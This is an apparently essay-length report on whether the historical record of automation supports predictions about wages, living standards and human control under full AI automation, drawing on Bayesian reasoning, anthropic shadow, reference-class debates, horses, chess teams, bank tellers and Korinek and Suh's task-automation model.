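Laplace's rule reduces every possible cause to one unknown number. A forecaster with particular theories in mind can use Bayes's theorem to compare them directly. Thomas (2024) explains in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that evidence shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made the evidence likely, in proportion to how likely they made it.

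Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to two theories. Under the first, automation never does lasting harm. Under the second, every wave of automation has a 50% chance of doing so. Five waves then pass without lasting harm. The probability of that outcome is 1 under the first theory and (1/2)⁵, or 1/32, under the second. The odds are now 32 to 1 in favor of the first theory, so the probability of the second has fallen from 1/2 to 1/33, or about 3%.

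If the second theory instead predicts harm only when no human tasks remain, it also gives the five good waves a probability of 1, because each wave left people with tasks to do. The waves then don't change the odds between the two theories, so the second theory's probability stays at 1/2. Fifty more good waves wouldn't change it either, as long as each one left work for people.

The difference is easiest to see if the forecaster starts by giving each of the three theories a probability of one third. After five good waves, the theory of harm at every wave falls to 1/65 and the other two rise to 32/65 each. The chance of lasting harm from the next ordinary wave drops from 1/6 to 1/130, but the chance of lasting harm from full automation stays at 1/2. It stays exactly the same because the starting probabilities are equal, but whatever the starting probabilities, the good waves don't change the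 ratio between the probability of a break at the end and that of the optimistic theory.

Other theories fall in between. The risk of lasting harm might grow as machines come closer to doing everything, say from 2% in the first wave to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32% in the next four. Under such a theory, the probability of five good waves is about 49%. If this theory and the optimistic one start at even odds, five good waves lower its probability only from one half to about one third. If it is true and the risk doubles again, the sixth wave has a 64% chance of causing lasting harm.

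The same is true of the failed warnings of mass unemployment. They are strong evidence against theories that replacing many workers is enough to cause it, but little evidence against a theory that it will happen once machines can also do the remaining work, because machines have never been able to do that.

The past record doesn't support the theory that a break is coming over a rival that predicted the same record. The 1/2 in the example came from the even starting odds, and a forecaster who started at 1% would still be at 1%. Anyone who expects a break has to argue for it on other grounds, for instance by showing that scarce labour caused the wage gains. Able people have also repeatedly given persuasive reasons for a break that didn't come, which counts somewhat against arguments of this kind.

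### Disasters that leave no observers

An event that killed every observer could never appear in anyone's record of past outcomes. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes history a misleading guide to the risk of extinction. They focus mainly on natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, here a volcanic eruption. It happens in a given period with probability *P*, and humanity survives it with probability *Q*. Suppose there are 1,000 planets like Earth, with *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1. On 500 of them there is no eruption. The other 500 have one, and people survive on only 50. That leaves 550 planets with people who can study the geological record, and 50 of those planets, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was one in two, 5.5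 times as high.

In general, the true chance is (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q* times the frequency among survivors. This factor grows without limit as survival becomes less likely. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

Thomas accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion because it leaves out the evidence that the planet survived. Suppose geologists find one eruption in eleven periods and want to know whether the true chance per period is 1/2 or 1/11. Among planets that survived, this record is about four times as common if the chance is 1/2. But a planet is about 280 times as likely to survive eleven periods if the chance is 1/11. Together, these effects favour the lower chance by about 72 to 1. Over a long history the two effects cancel, and the observed frequency becomes a good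 estimate of the true chance.

Thomas supports this with an imagined Martian who studies Earth's geology. Her existence never depended on Earth's volcanoes, so her evidence is not subject to an anthropic shadow, and she will estimate the risk from the observed frequency. A human with the same knowledge has no reason to estimate it differently. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, makes a related criticism, that the argument for the shadow includes one factor in the probability but omits another. Philosophers still disagree about how to treat the fact of one's own existence as evidence, and Thomas acknowledges taking a side in that dispute.

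Whoever is right, the shadow can't hide a fall in wages, because people would survive to record it. It could hide only a loss of control that killed everyone, which looms and tractors could not have caused. The volcano model also assumes that the chance of disaster stays constant. So even if Thomas is right, a long safe record measures the danger of the machines that existed at the time, and is much weaker evidence about machines with new abilities.

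### The fund that always paid

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2024 dialogue *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* argues against the common charge that people who predict a break in a good record rely on theory while their opponents rely on evidence. In the dialogue, everyone who has withdrawn money after two years from an investment fund run by Bernie Bankman has received 144% of what they put in. The fund's spokesperson tells the public to trust these results and ignore "words words words" about what Bankman might be doing with the money.

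A character called the Epistemologist answers that nobody has observed the next investors being repaid. To predict future repayments from past ones, the spokesperson needs a theory of where the money comes from. Bankman may be investing well, or he may be paying old investors with the deposits of new ones. Both theories predict the payments so far, and both, including the theory that he is honest, go beyond what anyone has observed.

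As a compromise, a Scientist in the dialogue suggests extrapolating only within the context of the past observations. The Epistemologist replies that choosing a context already requires a theory. Everyone agrees that the payments would stop after a nuclear war, although nobody has observed that either. Someone could also object that all measurements of the electron's mass come from before 2025, but physicists rightly ignore that difference in context.

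Yudkowsky accepts simple extrapolation in some cases. A physicist who has measured the same mass for the electron every year should predict the same value next year, because nobody knows anything else that bears on the question. Funds are different, because people know a good deal about them, including that steady returns of 20% a year are extremely hard to earn honestly. He also allows forecasters to rely on the "outside view", a prediction from how similar cases turned out, if there is only one defensible set of similar cases and the new case is as similar to them as they are to each other. This year's holiday shopping meets the second condition, since it differs from last year's no more than last year's differed from the year before. The automation of weaving differed in many ways from that of bookkeeping, but both left people other work to move into. Full automation would not, so it fails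 the second condition when the prediction is about wages.

The dialogue then applies the lesson to AI safety. Someone argues that future systems will be safe because current ones haven't destroyed anybody, and the characters treat this as a repeat of the spokesperson's mistake. One reviewer of the dialogue objected that they could find nobody who made this argument in 2024. Another reader pointed to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a 2025 essay by Barnett and colleagues. The reviewer replied that Barnett and colleagues instead work out what the opposing theory predicts about the behaviour of current AI, and argue that the observations don't match those predictions.

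The objection is a strong one for automation too. George's confidence that the past will repeat itself is close to the spokesperson's, but he also offers a mechanism, the growth of human wants. Comparing him to a fraudulent fund would be unfair and would distract from the question of whether that mechanism would still work under full automation.

Another reply is that long chains of theory have a poor record. Two examples that looked sound to intelligent readers are Ricardo's wage fund and Heilbroner's claim that people would run out of things to buy. Hume himself advised against arguments that are too fine or chains of consequences that are too long, because something is sure to happen that upsets the reasoning. If an argument has nine independent steps and each is 90% likely to be right, the chance that all nine are right is about 39%.

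This is a good reason to distrust detailed stories about how full automation will unfold. It is a weaker reason to distrust the claim that wages rose because labour was scarce and may fall when it isn't, since that argument has only a couple of steps. It also doesn't support the optimistic prediction, because a forecaster who distrusts all theories of what happens at full automation must also distrust the theory that nothing important changes. The reasonable response is to be less certain of both the optimistic and the pessimistic predictions.

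### The facts behind a good extrapolation

If a past record can support a prediction only with the help of a theory, forecasters need a way to tell good theories from bad ones. *A Material Theory of Induction*, by the philosopher John Norton (2003), begins with two inferences: some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples do; and some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples do. The first is so safe that chemistry textbooks rely on a few measurements, but the second is weak. Both inferences have the same form, so no rule about form can explain the difference.

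The two cases differ because bismuth is a chemical element, while "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. Samples of an element generally share their physical properties, although there are exceptions such as sulphur, which has several forms with different melting points. Norton argues that every sound induction depends on a local fact like this one about elements, which he calls its material postulate. On this view, we need to know about emeralds to see why "green" is a better guide than "grue".

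The approach gives a forecaster something specific to investigate, such as whether a substance is an element, whereas nobody can say how risky it is in general to reason from "some" to "all". It also shows how one can predict something without any precedent. Astronomers found Neptune by using Newton's law of gravity and irregularities in the motion of Uranus to work out where an unseen planet must be.

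Two centuries of automation support predictions about wages, living standards and human control to different degrees. They support predicting higher wages because producing more has required more human work, or more valuable human work. Under full automation this is no longer true, except where customers insist on a person. The main reason to expect higher living standards is that machines make goods cheaper and more plentiful. That could easily continue under full automation, but households would also need an income or some other claim on the goods, which wages have supplied until now. People could expect to keep control because machines stopped working when people stopped tending them, but this will no longer be true once machines can tend themselves.

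Norton thinks that his theory also escapes Hume's problem. Each induction relies on a fact, which earlier inductions support in turn. He admits that it is unclear where the chain ends, but sees no proof that it ends badly. Others have found gaps in the theory. The philosopher Daniel Steel (2005) argues in *The Facts of the Matter* that the main disputes about induction are about the standards people ought to apply, which facts alone can't settle. Peden (2021), in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, discusses a challenge from the philosopher Richard Dawid, who describes an imaginary physical system in which some inductions seem reasonable although no local fact supports them. Neither objection helps someone extrapolating wages much, because the relevant facts are available and people can argue about them.

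Steel's later book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) deals with a more practical difficulty in studying one system, such as a rat, to learn about another, such as a person. To know that the rat is a good model, researchers need to know that the same mechanism operates in people. But if they already knew how the mechanism works in people, they wouldn't need the rat. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. According to Reiss (2017), it arises when the two systems differ in important ways and researchers can't examine the target as closely as the model.

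Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the model step by step. They then compare the model and the target only at the steps where the two are most likely to differ. If any difference at an early step would also cause a difference at a later one, they can check the later step alone. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mould on nuts and grain, which causes liver cancer in rats but seems to do so far less in mice. Because people process the poison more as rats do, Steel holds that rats are the better guide to its effects on people. Infant mice do develop tumours, however, so the contrast between rats and mice is not absolute.

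*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares this method with three others, including simply counting past cases, and uses the development of statins as a case study. It concludes that an extrapolation is more reliable the more directly researchers have shown the mechanisms to be similar. Other differences may not matter. In Reiss's economic example, whether printing more money raises prices depends on a country's banking system and on how its sellers set prices, so those are the features to compare before applying one country's result to another.

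By the same reasoning, it may not matter that AI runs on chips while looms ran on steam. The chain from automation to higher wages has roughly four steps. Machines lower costs, customers then have more to spend, they buy more, and producers hire people to meet the extra demand. The first three steps could all hold under full automation, but the fourth is the most likely to differ. Nobody can examine a fully automated economy, so the extrapolator's circle is an even bigger problem here than in medicine. But we already know something about the fourth step, because full automation by definition means that producers *could* supply everything without hiring anyone.

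Social scientists have reason to be cautious about comparative process tracing, because they rarely know a mechanism as well as a toxicologist does. Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, calls it the best analysis of extrapolation so far, but examines doubts about its use in social science and suggests that some good extrapolations do without it. For example, before the United States government auctioned radio spectrum in 1994, economists tested auction designs in the laboratory. The real auction went much as they expected, partly because the government could build it to match the design they had tested. A government can't design an economy that precisely, but it can decide who owns the machines and who receives the income from them. Whether past living standards are a good guide to future ones therefore depends partly on decisions that people haven't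 made yet.

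## Which other long trends reversed near their end?

A forecaster can also look at how often other long trends broke, and why, but first has to decide which trends are comparable. This is the reference class problem. A single event belongs to many sets of past cases, and the sets often give different answers. A forecaster who groups full automation with the loom, the tractor and the computer would expect higher wages, because wages rose in the long run after each of them. Grouping it with the replacement of working horses by engines would instead lead the forecaster to expect wages too low to live on. The forecaster could also treat full automation as unlike anything before, since no machine has ever been able to do everything people do, but would then have no past cases on which to base a prediction.

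### Choosing what to compare

Sometimes the right class of past cases to use for a forecast is obvious. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once helped to write a school curriculum that his team expected to finish in about two years. A colleague who knew of similar projects recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) reproduces a conversation in which Kahneman contrasts this case with predicting a film's success, where one could use the director's earlier films or other films of the same genre. He thought that Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford specialist in such forecasts, would advise choosing more than one class and looking at the statistics for each.

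Yudkowsky sets two stricter conditions for using an "outside view". There must be a single defensible class of past cases, and the new case must be as similar to its members as they are to each other. Both conditions hold in the experiments that made the method famous. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is also what they remembered doing in the past. Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* argues that this success doesn't carry over to self-improving AI, because people choose the class that gives the answer they already favour. He calls the resulting dispute "reference class tennis". One commenter had grouped AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which by his count had never come true. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with past accelerations of growth. The farming population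 doubled about every 860 years and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15, so Hanson projected that the next economy might double in a week or two.

Hanson replied that he had never offered this projection as the end of the discussion, and that arguments from inner mechanisms deserve suspicion because they involve longer chains of inference. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) had earlier proposed a class made up of past predictions of events "so different from existing events that nothing else was similar", and suggested counting how many came true. Yudkowsky answered in the same exchange that if a class isn't immediately obvious, nobody can make one up and call it an outside view. Hanson's count would be useful for judging how far to trust people who announce a break, but it would be little help in judging whether a particular break has a cause.

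In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, says he thinks the phrase "outside view" now does more harm than good. He says it used to mean only a prediction from similar past cases, known as a reference class. People now also use it for extending a trend line, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, or dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class, yet the others benefit from the good reputation that reference classes earned in experiments. He wants people to name the method they are using, and to say "analogy" when the cases are few and the similarities loose. One reviewer objected that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a word. Another reader still found it helpful to distinguish reasoning based on patterns, which is roughly what "outside" means, from reasoning about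 mechanisms.

In Kokotajlo's terms, the horse and the loom are both analogies for full automation, though the loom left people other work to move into. An analogy is useful only if the two cases share causes. Judging whether a reversed trend is a useful analogy therefore requires finding out what had kept it going and what changed.

### Horses

The economist Wassily Leontief used the decline of the horse to warn about the future of workers in 1983. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that he had also done so in 1966. The comparison is unsettling because horses did well for most of the Industrial Revolution. The American horse population grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, according to *You are not a horse*, an economist's newsletter that rejects the analogy. By 1960, only about 3 million horses and mules remained on farms.

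In a passage from *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee note that horse numbers kept rising even as the telegraph replaced the Pony Express and railways replaced the stagecoach. A railway could carry grain a thousand miles, but the grain still had to get from the farm to the station, so every new line created work for horses. Engines complemented horses as long as they could do only part of the hauling. With the internal combustion engine, trucks took over the short trips and tractors took over the fieldwork, and there was no third large use for draft animals.

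Some people who knew horses well still missed the change years after it began. *Editorial Warns of Coming Shortage of Horses and Mules, 1936* (2013) reprints an article that *The Southern Planter*, a farm magazine, published sixteen years after the peak. The article cited an industry association's estimate that about 15% of the herd had to be under two years old to keep the supply steady. Only about 9% of the horses and mules on farms were even under three. The magazine concluded that farmers would soon run short, but farmers were breeding fewer animals because they were buying tractors.

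DeLong, in *What would "peak human" look like?*, complains that economists who reassure workers rarely explain why their reasoning would not have reassured horses. They usually argue that cheaper goods free up spending and so create new jobs, but the same argument in 1910 would have implied that horses would always have enough work to earn their oats. DeLong thinks people fared better because every machine, from the potter's wheel to the jet engine, needed a human brain to control it, whereas horses supplied only power, which engines could replace completely. If he is right, wages survived mechanization because nothing else could control the machines, and AI is a direct attempt to build something else that can.

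There are two reasons not to apply the horse analogy to people too soon. Unemployment in the United States passed 10% in 1982 and seemed to be ratcheting up with each recession, as Leontief would have expected, but *Learning (more) from horse employment history* notes that the long climb ended there. *You are not a horse* points out that the claim that horses became obsolete because tractors could do what they did sounds like one step but is several, and that the same claim about people and AI involves even more. Horses basically had one job, whereas people do thousands of different things and can switch between them. This objection is strong while machines can do only some of those things, but it is much weaker under full automation, because a machine could also do whatever job a displaced worker switched to.

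Leontief also noticed that horses, unlike people, could not vote. *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016) recounts his joke that if horses had been able to join a political party, they might have obtained "the necessary appropriation from Congress". Brynjolfsson and McAfee take the point seriously and expect people to vote for policies that would spare them the horse's fate. People also own property, so someone with a pension, a house or shares in a robot company could live well even if their work were no longer worth paying for, whereas a horse in 1920 was fed only as long as its owner found it worth feeding.

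Ownership and votes weaken the analogy much more for living standards than for wages. Voters could tax the owners of machines and pay everyone an income, but they couldn't make a worker cheaper than a machine that costs a dollar an hour. They could reserve some jobs for people by law, for example by requiring a human driver on every bus. That would support the wages of those who got the jobs but make the service more expensive for everyone else. The protection is also uneven because many households own almost nothing, and DeLong asks what would happen to them.

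The horse population figures can also mislead. Horse numbers collapsed because owners stopped breeding them, but people don't disappear when employers stop needing them. The number of working horses is therefore comparable to the number of jobs, not the number of people. The horse population also recovered, growing for decades to about ten million in the United States, more than a third of its 1920 peak (Kilby, 2007, *The demographics of the U.S. equine population*). Most of these horses don't compete with engines, because their owners specifically want a horse to ride or keep. The closest human parallel is work that customers value because a person does it. This kind of demand brought back millions of horses but didn't restore the economic importance they had in 1920.

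### Chess players with computers

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The following year Kasparov helped launch a form of chess in which each player could consult a program during the game. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. Many writers on automation expected the same of work in the future, with a person and a machine together outperforming either alone. Human-machine teams still did slightly better than unaided programs in an open tournament in 2014. By the end of the 2010s that advantage had gone, and today a player who overrules a top program usually chooses a worse move.

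The teams had been stronger because programs calculated well but misjudged some long-term plans, which a person could correct. Suppose the human partner overrules the program ten times in a game. If seven of those changes are improvements, the team beats the program alone. If the program then gets better and only three of the changes are improvements, the person makes the team weaker without having become any less skilled.

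This reversal did not require a sudden advance. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined the rating of the best chess program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. The machines improved steadily while the value of the human partner rose, levelled off and turned negative. Measuring only how much the partner added in 2005 would not have revealed the steady improvement that caused the reversal.

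Chess is an unusually easy case for machines because it has fixed rules and every game has an indisputable result. Doctors know things about their patients that aren't in any program's data, so teamwork between people and machines could stay useful far longer in medicine than it did in chess. But the chess example still weakens a common argument about wages and control, which relies on people and machines working best together today. That may no longer be true once machines stop making the mistakes that people are good at catching.

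### Bank tellers and mill workers

Bank tellers' jobs survived the cash machine but declined once customers could bank by phone. The economist James Bessen found that between 1988 and 2004 the average urban branch in the United States fell from about 20 tellers to 13, while the number of urban branches grew by 43%. Together, these changes leave 93% of the original number of tellers (13/20 × 1.43), so the new branches almost made up for the lost positions. The total then fell from about 600,000 tellers in 2008 to about 350,000 in 2023. Cash machines had changed little, but fewer customers were visiting branches, so banks no longer responded to lower branch costs by opening more.

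In *Automation and Jobs* (2019), Bessen found a longer version of the same pattern in American manufacturing. Employment in textiles, steel and cars grew for decades as machines took over more of the work, then fell while the machines were still improving. Over the nineteenth century, machines eliminated about 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from more than 300,000 to about 16,000 in the mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth, and from more than 500,000 to about 100,000 in the steel industry. Employment in the car industry peaked later and has fallen less.

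Bessen's explanation is that demand became satisfied. If productivity rises by a factor *k*, prices fall in proportion, and each 1% price cut raises sales by *e*%, then employment changes by a factor of about *k* to the power (*e* − 1). For example, if output per worker doubles and *e* is 1.5, customers buy 2.8 times as much and the industry needs 41% more workers. If *e* is 0.5, customers buy only 1.4 times as much and the industry needs 29% fewer workers. In 1810 many people owned one set of clothes, and cheaper cloth let them buy more. Their great-grandchildren already had plenty of clothes, so further price cuts raised cloth sales only a little. Imports also reduced employment in these industries, but Bessen attributes the general rise and fall mainly to demand.

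Mill workers and tellers, unlike horses, could still do things that machines couldn't. They lost jobs because what customers wanted changed, and many found work in industries where demand was still growing. Total employment in the United States kept rising through the decline of textiles and steel. This is good evidence for the argument from history, because it shows that a trend can reverse in one part of the economy without reversing in the whole. But moving to a growing industry helps workers only if that industry needs people, and Bessen's formula assumes that each unit of output still takes some labour.

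### Trends that outlasted predictions of their end

In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected a growing population to run short of raw materials, accepted a bet from the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and bought $200 worth of each on paper. Simon would pay any rise in the basket's inflation-adjusted price by 1990, and Ehrlich would pay any fall. World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but the real price of the basket fell by more than half, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

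Simon had argued that scarcity tends to correct itself, because high prices give people a reason to find more of a metal, use less of it or replace it. Telephone companies, for example, were replacing copper wire with glass fibre, and drinks makers were choosing aluminium over tinned steel. Ehrlich was right that there was pressure on prices, but he underestimated this response. Simon was also lucky with the dates of the bet. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or Skill?*, reran it for every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won about 61% of them. The bet is therefore weaker evidence that prices reliably fall than its fame suggests, though it is still a good warning against predicting that a trend must end because something is finite.

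Defenders of the argument from history also cite a warning from finance against those who expect AI to break the pattern. In *This Time Is Different* (2009), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff gathered eight centuries of debt defaults and banking crises. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Nobody knows anything' and 'this time is different'*, summarizes their finding that governments and investors repeatedly convinced themselves that past crises wouldn't recur and were wrong. But those governments and investors expected good times to continue because the recent past looked good, and they ignored the crashes in the longer record. Reinhart and Rogoff could also draw on hundreds of crises with a recurring cause, too much debt, whereas full automation has no precedent.

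### Which trends people remember

People remember horses, chess teams and tellers because something surprising happened to them. Few people tell stories about trends that continued, such as a century of rising crop yields. Suppose 50 of 1,000 long trends reverse, and writers describe half of the reversals but only 1% of the other trends. Readers would hear about 25 reversals and 9 or 10 continuations, so more than 70% of the trends they heard about would have reversed, although the true rate is 5%.

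Selection can also work in the other direction, since someone who wants to reassure workers will pick farming and spreadsheets. In a comment on *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one reader complained that people can draw any conclusion they like from history by cherry-picking the technology. Setting the rules for choosing and judging cases before counting them partly addresses this problem. Two large projects have tried something like this.

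### Counting false alarms

The European Environment Agency published two volumes called *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2001 and 2013. Their case studies include leaded petrol, mercury and the pesticide DDT, which people used for years before governments acted on evidence of harm. The products' benefits were obvious at once, but their damage appeared later. The cases concern health and the environment, so they bear on living standards and the safety of machines more than on wages. The agency chose most of the cases because someone had ignored a warning, so they can't show how often warnings are right. In a review of the first volume, also titled *Late lessons from early warnings*, Maynard remarks that there is no way of knowing how often regulators get things right.

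To answer this criticism, the second volume includes a search for false alarms. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, including people from industry, and found 88 cases in which a government had supposedly acted against a danger that didn't exist. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was absent.

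Hansen and Tickner judged only four of the 88 cases to be genuine false alarms. These were a feared return of a corn disease in 1971, the American plan to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu in 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin in 1977, and official reluctance to allow the irradiation of food. They judged that about a third of the 88 were real risks, such as acid rain, and that the evidence was still unsettled for another third. In most of the other cases, either no government had acted on the alarm or critics had looked at only one of several risks.

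The 88 cases were alleged mistakes rather than a sample of all warnings, so four in 88 doesn't measure how often warnings prove false. The definition also leaves out false alarms that led to no regulation, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Most predictions of mass unemployment would be left out for the same reason. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects that the criteria count very uncertain risks as "real", for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. He thinks the search may have found so few false alarms because of how false alarms were defined. Still, the search shows that a list of supposedly debunked fears needs checking case by case, as do lists of failed warnings about machines.

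In the swine flu case, a perfect record misled people. When a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, officials knew that every previous new strain of flu had caused a major epidemic. Epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968 also suggested an eleven-year cycle. The government vaccinated 40 million people against the predicted epidemic, which fortunately never came.

### Counting sudden jumps

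AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in technological progress. It collected suggestions of dramatic advances, chose measures with available data, calculated the earlier rate of progress, and expressed each jump as the number of years of progress that arrived early. For example, if a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later a new device takes it to 800, then 100 years of progress have arrived in 5, which AI Impacts would count as a jump of 95 years. It called a jump "robust" if the new point clearly lay outside any reasonable continuation of the old trend.

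| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 88 | 20 (53%) |
| More than 100 years | 39 | 15 (39%) |
| Robust, more than 10 years | 20 | 16 (42%) |
| Robust, more than 100 years | 14 | 12 (32%) |

The group chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats these shares as rough upper limits for technology in general. Even among these trends, robust jumps of more than a century occurred only about once per trend in a thousand years of data, which implies a chance of about 5% over any fifty years. Some famous inventions produced no such jump. Penicillin, for example, didn't cause one in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling. Jumps tended to come with lasting changes of pace. Grace reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that 15 of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at least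 once, and that in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump.

All this is evidence of how fast technologies improve, not whether people benefit. The AI Impacts count can't give the probability that wages will fall under full automation, because wages could collapse without any jump in the technology, just as the chess teams lost their advantage to steadily improving programs. The count is more useful for showing how gradual progress can have sudden effects. For example, until 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship, and ships had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. That year an aeroplane made the first non-stop flight across, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

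Aeroplanes had been improving gradually since 1903, but none of that progress affected the crossing record until one could fly the whole distance. Grace similarly argues that someone tracking the speed of rockets could have predicted the first intercontinental missiles. In 1918, someone could have seen the change coming from a table of how far aeroplanes could fly, but not from a table of crossing times. For someone forecasting wages, two centuries of pay data are like the crossing times, while the number of tasks that still need a person and the cost of the machines that could do them are more like the aeroplane's range.

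## What happens to wages as the last tasks are automated?

In some economic models, wages depend on how many tasks still need a person and how many machines are available to do the rest. In several of these models, wages rise during a long period of partial automation, then fall steeply as automation nears completion. Output, which limits how high average living standards can go, usually keeps rising while wages fall.

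### Why automating part of a job can raise pay

As in Amodei's example, a worker who hands part of a job to machines can spend the whole day on the remaining tasks and produce more. A caterer who no longer has to cook can serve more parties, and her time is worth more because her customers need both the food and the service.

If every cook in town turns to serving, however, servers become plentiful and their pay falls, unless customers order many more parties. Automation raises pay by raising output and lowers it by crowding people into fewer tasks. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, argues that when machines do some steps of a complex task, demand for human work on the other steps rises, but it falls once machines can do the whole task. As long as one essential step needs people, their scarcity limits growth and employers pay more for their work.

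*Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social-science research, quotes David Autor making the same point with the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. He draws on a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer in which one failed step ruins the whole product. Making some steps cheaper or more reliable raises the value of the people who do the rest.

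*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to a single job. The quality of the job's output is the product of the qualities of its tasks, and the worker divides a fixed amount of time among them. Suppose a report needs research and writing, and an analyst who splits the day between them reaches a quality of 0.5 in each, or 0.25 overall. If a machine does the research at 0.9, the analyst can spend the whole day writing and reach 0.8. The report's quality rises to 0.72, almost three times as high, and the analyst's income can rise with it. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that common measures of exposure to AI, which add up the tasks machines could do, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other. Automating one task also changes the gain from automating the next, so a company may need to automate several at once, even if machines improve smoothly.

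Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a blog post about the paper, presents the paper as another reason to doubt that labour's share of income will collapse. But the paper's result about rising labour income applies to partial automation. If a machine also learns to write at 0.9, the company can produce a report of quality 0.81 without the analyst. Keeping the analyst would lower the quality to 0.72, through the same multiplication that earlier raised the analyst's pay.

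Wages may stop rising even before the last tasks are automated. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), data make machines steadily more productive. If tasks depend strongly on each other, the gain from higher productivity and the loss from workers crowding into the remaining tasks cancel exactly in the long run, and wages stagnate. If producers can more easily replace one task with another, some tasks are never automated and wages keep growing.

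### A worked example

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) formalises Korinek's account of scarce labour, discussed at the start of this report as a challenge to the argument from history. Korinek and Suh divide all work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face. They order the tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing a machine needs. In their model, machines can do every task below a frontier that rises over time. The tasks complement each other, so producers can't make up for a missing task by doing more of another.

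A small version of the model needs only a few numbers. Let *K* be the supply of machines and *L* the supply of labour, measured so that one unit of either does the same amount of work. Set *K* = 9 and *L* = 1. Let *F* be the share of tasks that machines can do. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers switch between tasks, is 0.5. If one task becomes twice as expensive as another, producers cut their relative use of it by only about 30%. Output *Y* and the wage *w* are then

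*Y* = 1/(*F*²/*K* + (1 − *F*)²/*L*)

*w* = *Y*²(1 − *F*)²/*L*²

These formulas hold until *F* reaches *K*/(*K* + *L*), which is 0.9 here. From there on, output is *K* + *L* = 10 and the wage is 1.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10% |

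When machines can do half the tasks, producers spread 9 units of machines over that half and 1 unit of labour over the other. Each automated task then gets nine times as much work as each human one. The human tasks limit total output, so employers pay well for them. As *F*, the share of tasks machines can do, rises, the machines are spread over more tasks and the workers are concentrated in fewer. At *F* = 0.8 an automated task gets only 2.25 times as much work as a human one, and at 0.9 they get the same amount. Labour is then no longer scarcer than machines, and any additional worker has to do tasks that machines can also do. The wage peaks at about *F* = 0.68 and is back at its starting level at 0.9, when a tenth of all tasks still need a person.

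Suppose an economist watches this economy until *F* reaches 0.7 and then extends the change since 0.5 in a straight line. For *F* = 0.9, the economist would predict output of 10.2, close to the true figure of 10, and a wage of 5.4, far above the true figure of 1. The data behind both forecasts are equally good, but the economist would predict a rise in the wage when it actually falls.

Korinek and Suh also simulate an economy in which wages turn from growth to decline much more sharply. It has ten units of machines, and its tasks depend on each other more strongly. Wages seem to grow exponentially until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Once machines can do about 83%, wages drop by roughly 85%. Stronger dependence between tasks raises peak wages but doesn't change the point at which labour stops being scarce, which depends only on the supplies of machines and people.

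The model simplifies by treating all workers as alike and letting any machine switch freely to any automated task. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of the most skilled can earn more and more while everyone else's pay falls to what a machine earns its owner. When they assume that newly automated tasks need special equipment, such as AI chips, wages first fall as the chips take over those tasks, then recover somewhat as more chips make the remaining human work more valuable.

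### Which side of the peak are wages on now?

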